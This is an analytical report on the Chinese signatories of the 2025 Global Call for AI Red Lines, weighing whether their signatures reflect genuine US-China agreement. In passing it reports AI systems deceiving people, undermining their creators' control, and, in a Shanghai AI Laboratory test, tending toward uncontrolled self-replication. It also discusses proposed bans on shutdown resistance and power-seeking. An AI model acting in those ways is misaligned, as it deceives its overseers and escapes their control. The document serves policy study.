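# Chinese signatories of the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

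## What the Call asks for and what a signature commits to

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open letter in which more than 300 public figures and 90 organisations urge governments to agree on international prohibitions for artificial intelligence by the end of 2026. Its organisers published it on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened its high-level week in New York. The signatories include Nobel laureates, former presidents, employees of the leading American AI companies, and scientists and institutions based in China. Whether the Chinese signatures show agreement across the US-China divide depends first on what the signatories agreed to, which is less than the campaign's name suggests.

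Three organisations ran the campaign. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) is a Paris non-profit that gives policy advice and does technical research on major AI risks. The Future Society, a non-profit founded in 2014, advises governments on AI. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Another 20 organisations joined as partners, according to the launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the letter that morning at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting, and the organisers scheduled a presentation at UN headquarters for three days later. The setting lent the letter some weight, but it remained a civil-society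 project that no UN body adopted.

### The text

The letter has fewer than 200 words. It opens with dangers that AI could make worse, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The next paragraph states that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, that people are still giving them more autonomy, and that many experts expect meaningful control over them to become harder to keep in the coming years.

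The Call does not use the word "extinction". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and was one of the two lead organisers, said in an online discussion that the team left it out because most of the heads of state and organisations would otherwise have refused to sign. Early signatories had also advised that loss of control was a more concrete idea for policymakers. In his view, loss of control comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

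The Global Call for AI Red Lines then asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that these are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The red lines should be clear and verifiable. They should build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all providers of advanced AI are held to the same thresholds. The text on the Call's website was the same in February 2026 as in July.

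The letter asks for an agreement with enforcement behind it, but it does not use the words "treaty" or "binding". Those words come from the material around it. In the press release, the organisers warned of what would happen without binding international rules, and reporters wrote about the call in similar terms. Jackson (2025) is titled *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, and PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) reports that the group wants governments to sign an internationally binding agreement. Somebody who read only the letter before signing asked for something close to a treaty, with its legal form left open.

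### Uses and behaviours

The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer published on an OECD website in the month of the launch, distinguishes the two kinds of prohibition (its views are its authors' own and not the OECD's). A prohibition on a use restricts the people who deploy or operate a system, while a prohibition on a behaviour requires the developer to build the system so that it will not do the prohibited thing even when a user tells it to.

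The two kinds of rule can differ widely on surveillance. A rule about uses would allow an AI system that can track people in public spaces, but forbid the police or a company to deploy it for mass surveillance. A rule about behaviours would require an AI agent to refuse to follow the neighbours' movements, even if its owner asked it to for home security. The agent would also have to resist "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a system's safeguards.

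The FAQ on the Call's website gives examples of both. In the July 2026 version, the examples of uses include handing nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to an AI system, and using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The organisers picked these partly because governments had already taken positions on them. The American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance. The list also includes autonomous weapons that kill without meaningful human control and systems that impersonate humans.

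The FAQ's proposed limits on AI behaviour would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and systems that humans cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. The World Economic Forum (2025) had published an article with much the same examples in March 2025, before the Call, and linked them to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

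The FAQ's categories are less precise than the explainer's. Its weapons example covers only deployment, while its self-replication example also covers development. The difference matters a lot for a company, because a developer could obey a rule against deployment and still keep the model for its own use.

Red lines on behaviour are also much harder to write and to satisfy. The explainer's method is to fix one boundary where a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another where it clearly is not, then narrow the grey area between them by working through cases. This suits self-replication, which consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is hard to define this way, if it can be done at all, because it is unclear whether the term should cover a persuasive answer, or a system's acquiring more computing power for a harmless goal set by a user. Once regulators have a definition, developers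 must prove before deployment that their system will not cross the line. For many current language models, the explainer concludes that "probably they cannot", first because nobody can trace well enough why the models produce what they do, and second because a successful analysis would probably show that they do cross the line. Those developers would have to design a different system.

The examples differ widely in how much change they would require. Someone who signed with nuclear command in mind was asking governments to write down a principle that the two most important of them had already accepted, while someone thinking of the explainer's behavioural red lines was asking for rules that much of the industry could not meet.

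### What a signer endorses

The letter contains no specific prohibition. In the FAQ, the organisers state that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. That sentence was on the website at launch and was still there in July 2026. By July the FAQ also carried a notice that its answers "may not capture every signatory's individual views". The July version refers to events of 2026, including a March report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, so nobody who signed in September 2025 can have read that version. The examples are therefore best read as the organisers' illustrations, not as a list of what the signatories want.

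Putting a specific red line into the letter would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", Segerie wrote, and even the core team could not agree on wordings. He thought some of the proposed wordings were worse than nothing, and that precise language had to come out of a negotiation.

A critic in the same discussion objected that the FAQ's examples read like generic targets for AI regulation and that there was no natural threshold for governments to converge on. Segerie answered that the Call asks for hard international rules, which goes well beyond asking companies to run safety tests. He added that aviation and nuclear power have no natural thresholds either, and that regulators there pick a tolerable chance of catastrophe per year. He did not much mind if the number for AI was ten times higher or lower, as long as there was one. This is a fair answer to the point about thresholds,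 but it does not help establish what a given signatory would accept, and Segerie conceded that the breadth of the letter could look vague or even evasive.

He also said that the FAQ makes it "pretty clear what people are signing on for", but that is hard to reconcile with the notice now on the FAQ.

A signer does endorse the Call's diagnosis and its demand. Segerie emphasized the diagnosis. He argued that no statement with such broad support had been so direct about AI surpassing human abilities and people losing control of it. But signers may not agree with every part of the diagnosis. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who writes about AI for a wide public, published his reservations in *AI red lines* on the day of the launch. He wrote that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the sentence about AI surpassing humans, and that he had a different view of what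 current models are doing. He signed anyway because he thought the world had done too little about the risks. Other signatories may have had reservations that they did not publish.

The letter is addressed to governments, and its signatories make no pledge about their own conduct, including what they build or sell. This matters most for the AI developers among the signatory organisations, such as the Chinese company Z.ai. By signing, a developer asks governments to hold it and its competitors to shared thresholds at some later date, without accepting any limits in the meantime.

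A person's signature also does not bind their employer. The website has separate forms and lists for individuals and organisations. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed as an individual, and OpenAI is not among the signatory organisations. Some people signed both as individuals and for their organisations. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'* reports that the director of a Nigerian press-freedom group did so.

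Work on choosing specific red lines began after the letter was published. The organisers report six workshops in five countries over the next six months. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (The Future Society, 2026) describes one at which participants named risks they thought should never be permitted, then discussed whether a prohibition would be politically feasible and technically measurable. The organisers report that the same six areas came up independently at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and the safety of children. "Independently" may be too strong, because the campaign convened the workshops and its own FAQ includes all six areas.

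### How the organisers collected signatures

Before the launch, the organisers sought out particular people to sign. The Global Call for AI Red Lines thanks two team members in its acknowledgements for identifying key signatories. Some of Segerie's colleagues had thought they could finish the project within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but it took them until September.

Since then anyone "of significant standing or achievement" has been able to apply through the website. The team takes up to 48 hours to review each submission before publishing the name, and sends a confirmation email. The bar for standing does not seem very high. In May 2026, the page Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* listed "Initial Signatories" separately from a further list headed "All Signatories", which included a doctoral student and a regional manager of a furniture company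 alongside professors and heads of institutes. The campaign relies mainly on the names on its home page and under "Initial Signatories".

At launch the organisers announced more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations. By the end of July 2026 the home page gave 300+ prominent figures and 90+ organisations. Most of the support, in other words, was there on the first day. The number of former heads of state and ministers went from 9 to 11. The figures for prizewinners do not allow a comparison, because the organisers counted 10 Nobel laureates at launch and later merged Nobel and Turing Award winners into a single total of 15. (The Turing Award is the highest prize in computer science.)

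The list of organisations has small errors. In July 2026 it included one Bangladeshi network twice and omitted Media Rights Agenda, whose director had signed on the group's behalf. A missing name is therefore weak evidence that an organisation declined to sign.

### The proposed route to an agreement

The organisers proposed a series of diplomatic steps for 2026. A group of willing countries, perhaps drawn from those already working together on AI through the G7, would put red lines on the agendas of the G7, the G20 and BRICS. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. At the AI summit in Delhi in February, states could endorse a first set, building on companies' voluntary promises in Seoul in 2024 to define intolerable levels of risk. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would then consult scientists, civil society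 and industry, and summarise the results in an outcome document at its Geneva meeting in July.

The organisers proposed that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly adopt a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers of willing states issue a joint statement launching negotiations on a binding treaty. Either way, treaty talks would only be starting by then. This plan was much more modest than the letter people signed, which calls for red lines to be in operation and enforced by the same date.

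The agreement's legal form was still unsettled after the launch. In November 2025 the research agenda *AI Red Lines* listed the type of agreement to pursue for a given red line as an open question, with a Security Council resolution among the options. The organisers had firmer ideas about enforcement. Governments would write the agreement into national law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would independently check that companies in every country comply.

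## Who signed from China, and how they compare with Western signatories

Nine of the Call's initial signatories work at institutions in mainland China, and four Chinese organisations also signed. The nine are mostly senior academics in Beijing, and six hold posts at Tsinghua University. The Western signatories are much more mixed, including former heads of government, members of parliament, campaigners and dozens of AI company employees.

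A signatory counts as Chinese here if the Call's website lists them as holding a post at an institution in mainland China, whatever their nationality or surname, so someone born in Shanghai who teaches at Berkeley does not count. Hong Kong and Taiwan are counted separately. The initial signatories are the people listed on the website's home page and those under the heading "Initial Signatories" on a second page.

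### Nine people and four organisations

The table's second column gives each person's post as listed on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website. Most of the additional posts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which publishes a list of people who have signed its statements. Yao's deanships at Tsinghua also appear in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

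| Signatory | Post on the Call's website | Additional posts | Where on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Chi-Chih Yao | Professor, Tsinghua University | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences; dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Home page |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and chair professor at the university; previously president of Baidu | | Home page |
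| Xue Lan | Dean, Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University | Director of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Home page |
| Yi Zeng | Dean, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Research director at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Home page |
| Jie Tang | Founder, Z.ai | Professor of computer science, Tsinghua University | Initial Signatories |
| Huang Tiejun | Chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Professor of computer science, Peking University | Initial Signatories |
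| Brian Tse | Founder and CEO, Concordia AI | | Initial Signatories |
| Liang Zheng | Vice dean, Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | | Initial Signatories |
| Xianyuan Zhan | Associate professor, Tsinghua University | | Initial Signatories |

Yao is a theoretical computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner. Xue is a public policy scholar whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng studies brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, and has sat on a UN advisory body on AI. Tse's Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, is the closest to a civil-society group among the nine people's employers.

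Zhang's former job at Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, has caused some confusion. The eWeek article *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* lists Baidu among the companies where signatories have worked or still work. Zhang left before he signed, and the call's website lists no current Baidu employee.

The four organisations are BAAI, Beijing-AISI, Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. BAAI is a non-profit research institute that the Beijing city government helped set up. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, develops the GLM language models. The Shanghai institute is a different body from the better-known Shanghai AI Laboratory, which did not sign.

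Counting individuals and organisations together would overstate Chinese support, because three of the four organisations are led or were founded by people who also signed individually. Huang chairs BAAI, Zeng heads Beijing-AISI and Tang founded Z.ai. Only the Shanghai institute has no such overlap. Most of the Chinese individuals who signed work at Tsinghua, but neither the university nor any of its institutes signed.

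### Doubtful cases, later signers, Hong Kong and Taiwan

Yuyin Liu, an initial signatory, belongs in the Hong Kong count rather than on the Chinese list. Liu is chief commissioner of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association, which was incorporated in Hong Kong in 2021, according to *Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association*, a profile by the UNESCO-backed higher education centre UNESCO-ICHEI. The association's fellows come from Stanford and Oxford as well as Peking University and Tsinghua.

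The other case is the Artificial Intelligence International Institute, a think tank that signed the Call. ISAIL, an Indian society for AI and law that also signed, describes the institute as based in Singapore in its profile of the founder, James Ong. The institute is therefore not Chinese by the rule used here.

Few people in mainland China have signed through the public form since the launch. Of the several hundred signers added by May 2026, four gave a mainland workplace: Yin Lan, a teacher at Guizhou Normal University; Chen Tianhao, the founder of a Beijing law firm; Qi Jiayin, a professor at Guangzhou University; and Congrui Wang, the general manager of a technology company in Tianjin. They are less prominent than the initial nine. Two other later signers work in Hong Kong: Bryan Druzin, who teaches law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Belinda Shum, an AI engineer at an insurance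 company.

The home page features Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs & Foundation, is an initial signatory, and his foundation signed as an organisation. Pei-Ting Sarah Chou, who works for a society of regulatory professionals in Taiwan, signed later.

Merging the three places would raise the number of initial signatories only slightly, from 9 to 12. But it would badly distort the comparison by profession, because Tang would become the only "Chinese" politician for having served in a government that Beijing does not recognise.

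### The size of the Chinese share

The home page features 65 people, three of whom organised the campaign. Four of the 65 (about 6%) are Chinese, while about two dozen work at American institutions. The second page lists some 227 more initial signatories, five of whom are Chinese, bringing the Chinese total to 9 out of about 292, or 3%. Four of the roughly 100 signatory organisations are Chinese.

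The organisers featured four of the nine initial signatories from China on the home page, compared with roughly a fifth of the others. They may have chosen the four for their seniority, and Yao's Turing Award alone would justify including him. But a campaign for a worldwide agreement also has an obvious reason to display Chinese names, and visitors who see only the home page will overestimate how many there are.

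Five of the nine Chinese signatories (56%) are listed on the website with a Tsinghua post, and Tang, who is also a professor there, makes six (67%). Xue and Liang Zheng help to run the same Tsinghua institute. Oxford has about ten initial signatories, counting fellows and advisers, which is under 4% of the total. Because the Chinese group is so small, a handful of conversations inside one university could have produced most of it, so the list is not a reliable sample of opinion among Chinese AI researchers.

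### Who had signed by the day of the launch

The Global Call for AI Red Lines website now lists nearly 300 people in its two "initial" groups, well above the figure in the launch press release. Some of them probably joined later, so the "initial" label does not prove that a person had signed by 22 September 2025.

Yao is the only person from mainland China named in the organisers' press release. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, published the week of the launch, mentions Zhang and Huang as senior Chinese scientists among the signatories. So there is good evidence that three of the nine had signed by the launch or within days of it. The other six may well have done so too, but the label is the only evidence for that.

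The order of the organisations on the website is weak evidence of when they signed. The first sixty or so are roughly alphabetical, and the rest follow in no clear order, perhaps because the organisers added them one by one. BAAI and Beijing-AISI are in the alphabetical part, Z.ai is at about the 65th place, and the Shanghai institute is at about the 73rd. The organisers announced 70 organisations at launch, so Z.ai probably signed just in time to be included and the Shanghai institute probably signed later. This is guesswork, and a redesign of the page could have changed the order.

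Zeng is the only Chinese signatory among the eight people with statements on the home page. The press release includes six of those statements, but not his. He asks both people and AI systems for "unity of knowing and acting", a phrase that recalls the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming's doctrine that nobody truly knows what is right without acting on it. He adds that it will take the whole world to save this generation and the next. Zeng does not mention any particular red line or government.

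Chinese state media did not mention the Chinese signatories at the launch, at least in English. On 23 September, CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, published *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), a story from the French news agency AFP. It names no individual signatory, Chinese or Western. The only employers it mentions are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, so a reader would have assumed the signatories were Western. *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' in open letter* (2025), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, opens with the same AFP text.

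CGTN kept AFP's examples of possible red lines, including mass surveillance and social scoring, which Western critics often accuse China of practicing. Its editors evidently did not find the letter too sensitive to report. They also did not present Chinese scientists as leaders in AI safety, though they easily could have. One wire story for a foreign audience is weak evidence of an official attitude, but it does not support the idea that Beijing was using the signatures for publicity.

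### Politicians and campaigners

The two groups differ most in how many politicians they include. The home page lists Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy, along with former presidents of Colombia and Peru and former ministers from several countries. The initial signatories also include eight sitting legislators. Three were members of the European Parliament when they signed, including Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through it. Two sit in the British House of Lords and one each in the Italian and Swedish parliaments. The eighth is Scott Wiener, a California state senator who has written AI safety legislation. Five more members of the European Parliament signed later.

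None of the Chinese signatories appears with a political office, past or present. Xue comes closest, as an adviser to the State Council.

This contrasts with Europe and Latin America more than with the United States. Wiener is a state politician, and the website identifies nobody as a member of Congress or a federal official. Neither the Chinese nor the US government, the two whose agreement matters most, has a serving member on the list. The other American signatories, like the Chinese ones, come from universities, companies and non-profits.

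The Western signatories also include many full-time campaigners. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which calls for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, which lobbies politicians on the subject. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation for AI policy. The list has no Chinese equivalent, which is unsurprising because China leaves little room for independent political campaigning. Concordia AI advises and convenes people but does not organise protests.

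### Academics and their seniority

Both groups include many academics, but at different career stages. Eight of the nine Chinese signatories lead or help lead an institution or a company. The exception is Zhan, an associate professor. The Western academics range from postdoctoral researchers to Nobel laureates. About twenty of the initial signatories are emeritus professors, nearly all at Western universities. None of the Chinese signatories is listed as emeritus.

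Signing may have been riskier for Chinese signatories than for many Western ones. Geoffrey Hinton is retired from the University of Toronto and can say largely what he likes about AI. A dean at a Chinese state university has a post to protect and a party committee above him, and would presumably think twice about signing a letter that the authorities disliked. Each Chinese signature may therefore carry more weight than a typical Western one, though the same pressures make it harder to know how freely the signatory signed.

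The Western signatories also come from a wider range of fields and include philosophers, lawyers, physicists, economists and a climate scientist. The Chinese academics work mainly on computing or technology policy, and several of them train people who go on to build AI systems.

### Companies and their employees

Thirty-eight of the initial signatories on the second page, about one in six, currently work at Google, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI. At least four more are on the home page: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, one of its co-founders; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Most of the 38 are much less senior. They include software engineers, product managers and safety researchers such as Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its alignment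 methods can fail.

Only one of the nine Chinese signatories comes from a company that builds large language models, and he founded it. Nobody has signed from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot or MiniMax, which make most of China's other leading models.

Z.ai signed as an organisation, and its founder signed as an individual. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, and neither did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Transformer noted at the time. Many employees of the American companies did sign, but there is no sign of support among employees elsewhere in the Chinese industry.

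At the 2024 Seoul summit, Z.ai was the only Chinese company to join the international commitments on AI safety, according to a Carnegie Endowment article on Chinese companies' safety promises (2025). Other Chinese developers later made similar promises at home, which covered testing for severe threats and openness about what their models can do. They may therefore have some interest in safety even though they did not sign the Call. Without them, the Call has almost no corporate backing in China beyond Z.ai, which was already the Chinese company most willing to sign international documents.

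### Well-known Chinese figures who are missing

Several Chinese figures known for their work on AI safety are not on the list. They include Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI; Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who would have been the obvious Chinese counterpart to the retired Western politicians who signed.

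Fu and Zhang Hongjiang signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 that proposed specific red lines, as did Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Zhou attended a dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025, two months before the Call, where the scientists again asked for red lines. These people probably do not oppose the idea.

According to the list IDAIS publishes, 13 people from mainland China signed the Beijing statement, and 5 of them later signed the Call. Of the 11 signers from Western institutions, 8 did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that something other than their views on red lines kept some Chinese supporters from signing. The organisers may have had fewer contacts in China, and some people may have missed the invitation. A UN campaign run from Paris and Berkeley may also have looked riskier than a meeting with Chinese hosts.

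People missing from the Call's list of individuals may still support it. Wang Zhongyuan, the director of BAAI, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, both signed the Beijing statement. Neither is on the Call's list, but the organisations they run have signed it.

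## Two readings of the Chinese signatures

There seems to be little published commentary on the Chinese signatures. At the launch, Transformer noted that Ya-Qin Zhang and Huang Tiejun, like many other signatories, had already signed a 2024 statement that contains specific prohibitions. It expected the Call to change little, mainly because of American opposition, but did not discuss what the Chinese names might mean. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* described the letter as the latest in a long series of appeals that "increasingly feel like experts screaming into the void", and Semafor thought it unlikely that the US or China would slow down to enact red lines. Commenters on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the organisers' announcement on a discussion forum, argued about extinction, superintelligence and the history of arms treaties,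 but not about the signatories in Beijing.

Specialists in Chinese AI policy were no more interested. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Brian Tse's organisation Concordia AI, covers a Chinese standard released on the day of the launch and a vice foreign minister's speech at the UN two days later, but not the Call. Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest's *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers three weeks after the launch, discusses Yao, Xue and Zeng by name but does not mention that all three had just signed the Call.

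The evidence for both readings is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from what the signatories have signed and said elsewhere, and from what analysts have written about them and their institutions.

### The case for real agreement

Most of the Chinese signatories had been publicly involved in AI safety before September 2025. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang founded IDAIS, a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, in October 2023 with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian Turing Award winner. All four later signed the Call. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' overview of the meetings, six of the nine Chinese signatories have signed at least one IDAIS statement.

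The most important document is IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. It proposes five prohibitions, and its first sentence warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng and Huang all signed it. The Call does not mention extinction, but these five had already accepted stronger language.

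Jie Tang signed a later IDAIS statement from Venice, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, in September 2024. It asks that developers demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. Tang was chief scientist of Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, so he was asking this of his own company. Brian Tse, Liang Zheng and Xianyuan Zhan are not on the IDAIS list, but Tse told the 2024 AI summit in Seoul that consensus on international red lines was urgently needed, according to remarks published by Concordia AI.

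Two months before the Call, Yao and Xue took part in another dialogue, in Shanghai. The resulting statement says that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. It calls on governments to require safety evaluations of advanced models, and on the international community to set "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The Call makes much the same demand in less specific terms.

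In spring 2026, Yao and Zhang signed another declaration, in London, on cyberattacks and biological weapons. It warned that groups with minimal technical capacity would have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua University publicised the declaration on its website, which suggests that a Chinese professor can sign such a document without embarrassing his employer. That makes it easier to believe that the signatories meant what they signed, but it also suggests that they risked little by signing.

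Some of the Chinese signatories have made much more alarming statements than the Call does. Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might replace humans and cause their extinction. He also signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). He was speaking to a domestic audience that included the Chinese industry. A year later he warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

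The signatories also have a channel to the Chinese state through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which has some official backing and includes Yao, Xue and Zeng among its leaders. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted its launch in Paris in February 2025. A document presented there recommends that scientists and governments establish a consensus on "risks and red lines". So seven months before the Call, three of its signatories were already leading a body that wanted red lines.

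MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026) is a good example of this reading. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The memo collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, including Xi Jinping, his premier, Yao, Xue and Zeng, as evidence of "their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Neither the original memo nor MIRI's October update cites the Call. This is odd, because Yao, Xue and Zeng are among the memo's main sources and all three signed the Call, which demands an international agreement.

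The memo lists quotations chosen because they are promising, so it can show that Chinese figures talk about coordination but not how much that talk matters. MIRI also includes Xue among those worried about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI, but quotes him only as complaining that existing agreements are fragmented. In their paper, Singer and colleagues give better evidence of Xue's concern, noting that he and Yao co-wrote an article in *Science* that warns of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

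### The Beijing red lines and the Call's examples

If the agreement is real, it should be possible to say what the two sides agree on. The table compares the five Beijing prohibitions with the ten examples in the July 2026 version of the Call's FAQ.

| Subject | Beijing statement, March 2024 | Examples in the Call's FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication and self-improvement | No system should be capable of copying or improving itself unless humans explicitly approve and help | No developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
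| Weapons of mass destruction | No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design them | No deploying systems that help people develop them |
| Cyberattacks | No system should be able to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | No uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Power-seeking | No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly | Absent |
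| Deception of designers or regulators | No system should be able to mislead them consistently about whether it would cross the other lines | Absent |
| Shutdown | Absent | No developing systems that people cannot terminate immediately after losing control |
| Nuclear weapons | Absent | No handing launch authority or critical command decisions to AI |
| Autonomous weapons | Absent | No weapons that kill without meaningful human control |
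| Surveillance | Absent | No use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Impersonation | Absent | No systems that deceive users into thinking they are human |
| Children | Absent | No AI-generated sexual abuse material or hidden manipulation of minors |
| Persuasion | Absent | No use of superhuman persuasion to manipulate large populations |

The lists share only three subjects, and the Beijing wording is stricter on all three. The Call's example on weapons covers only deployment, while the Beijing version also covers systems built but not released. The Call's example on cyberattacks forbids only uncontrolled release. On self-replication, the Beijing statement also covers a system that creates new AI systems at least as capable as itself, and it requires human help as well as approval. A model that built its own successor with an engineer's approval but no human help would break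 the Beijing rule, though perhaps not the Call's.

So Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng and Huang agreed to tougher rules on these three subjects in 2024 than the Call's organisers now suggest. A red line on self-replication would also restrict models that already exist. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether 21 language models tended to copy themselves when, for example, someone cut their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, Concordia AI reported in autumn 2025.

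The remaining seven examples include mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and nuclear command. Neither the Beijing statement nor the Call commits a Chinese signatory to a ban on AI in any of these areas, because the Call endorses no specific red line and the Beijing list includes none of the three. It would be wrong to say the nine called for an end to AI surveillance in China, although a reader could easily get that impression from the FAQ.

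The Chinese signatories did not refuse to call for a red line on surveillance. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton signed the same Beijing list, with the same omissions. The statement is about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and describes its list as non-exhaustive. Surveillance may have been off topic, though a meeting in Beijing co-hosted by BAAI was also an unlikely place to raise it. The evidence supports an agreement about systems that escape control or help people cause mass casualties, but not about how states use AI on their own citizens.

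### The case for symbolism

Sceptics can object that the Call names no prohibition, so people who want incompatible things could all sign it, and that signing commits nobody to act. Both objections are correct, but they apply equally to the Western signatories. Five of the nine Chinese signatories also put their names to the list of prohibitions in the Beijing statement, which many of the Western politicians and campaigners on the Call did not.

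Sceptics also argue that the Chinese signatories are a small circle who had signed this kind of statement before. Russell co-founded IDAIS with Yao and Zhang, and his research centre at Berkeley helped run the Call, so the organisers probably found Chinese supporters easily. On this view, the letter shows only that people who already agreed with one another still did, and it is not new evidence of agreement between China and the West.

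This is a strong objection to treating the Call as news, but a much weaker objection to the signatories' sincerity, because people who sign increasingly detailed statements over three years are more likely to believe them than people who sign once. The Western signatories Bengio, Hinton and Russell have also signed so many warnings about AI that one more tells us little about them.

Doubts about influence are more serious. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study of CnAISDA, believe that its leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. They are less sure that the government is, and judge that the Communist Party supports the association largely because it wants a seat in international discussions. They also judge that the experts are in the minority in Chinese policy circles, where the main concern is growth. CnAISDA gives China a voice abroad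 but imposes no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers.

The association also has very few resources. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website when Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote about it in October 2025. Britain's AI safety institute, by contrast, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Elmgren, Singer and Guest concluded in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had "so far taken little substantive action" on risks of global scale. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

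The launch document offers some support for this suspicion. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems. But the Chinese version keeps the red lines and the reference to existential risk. If the authors had written about safety only to please foreigners, they would presumably have removed these from the Chinese text first.

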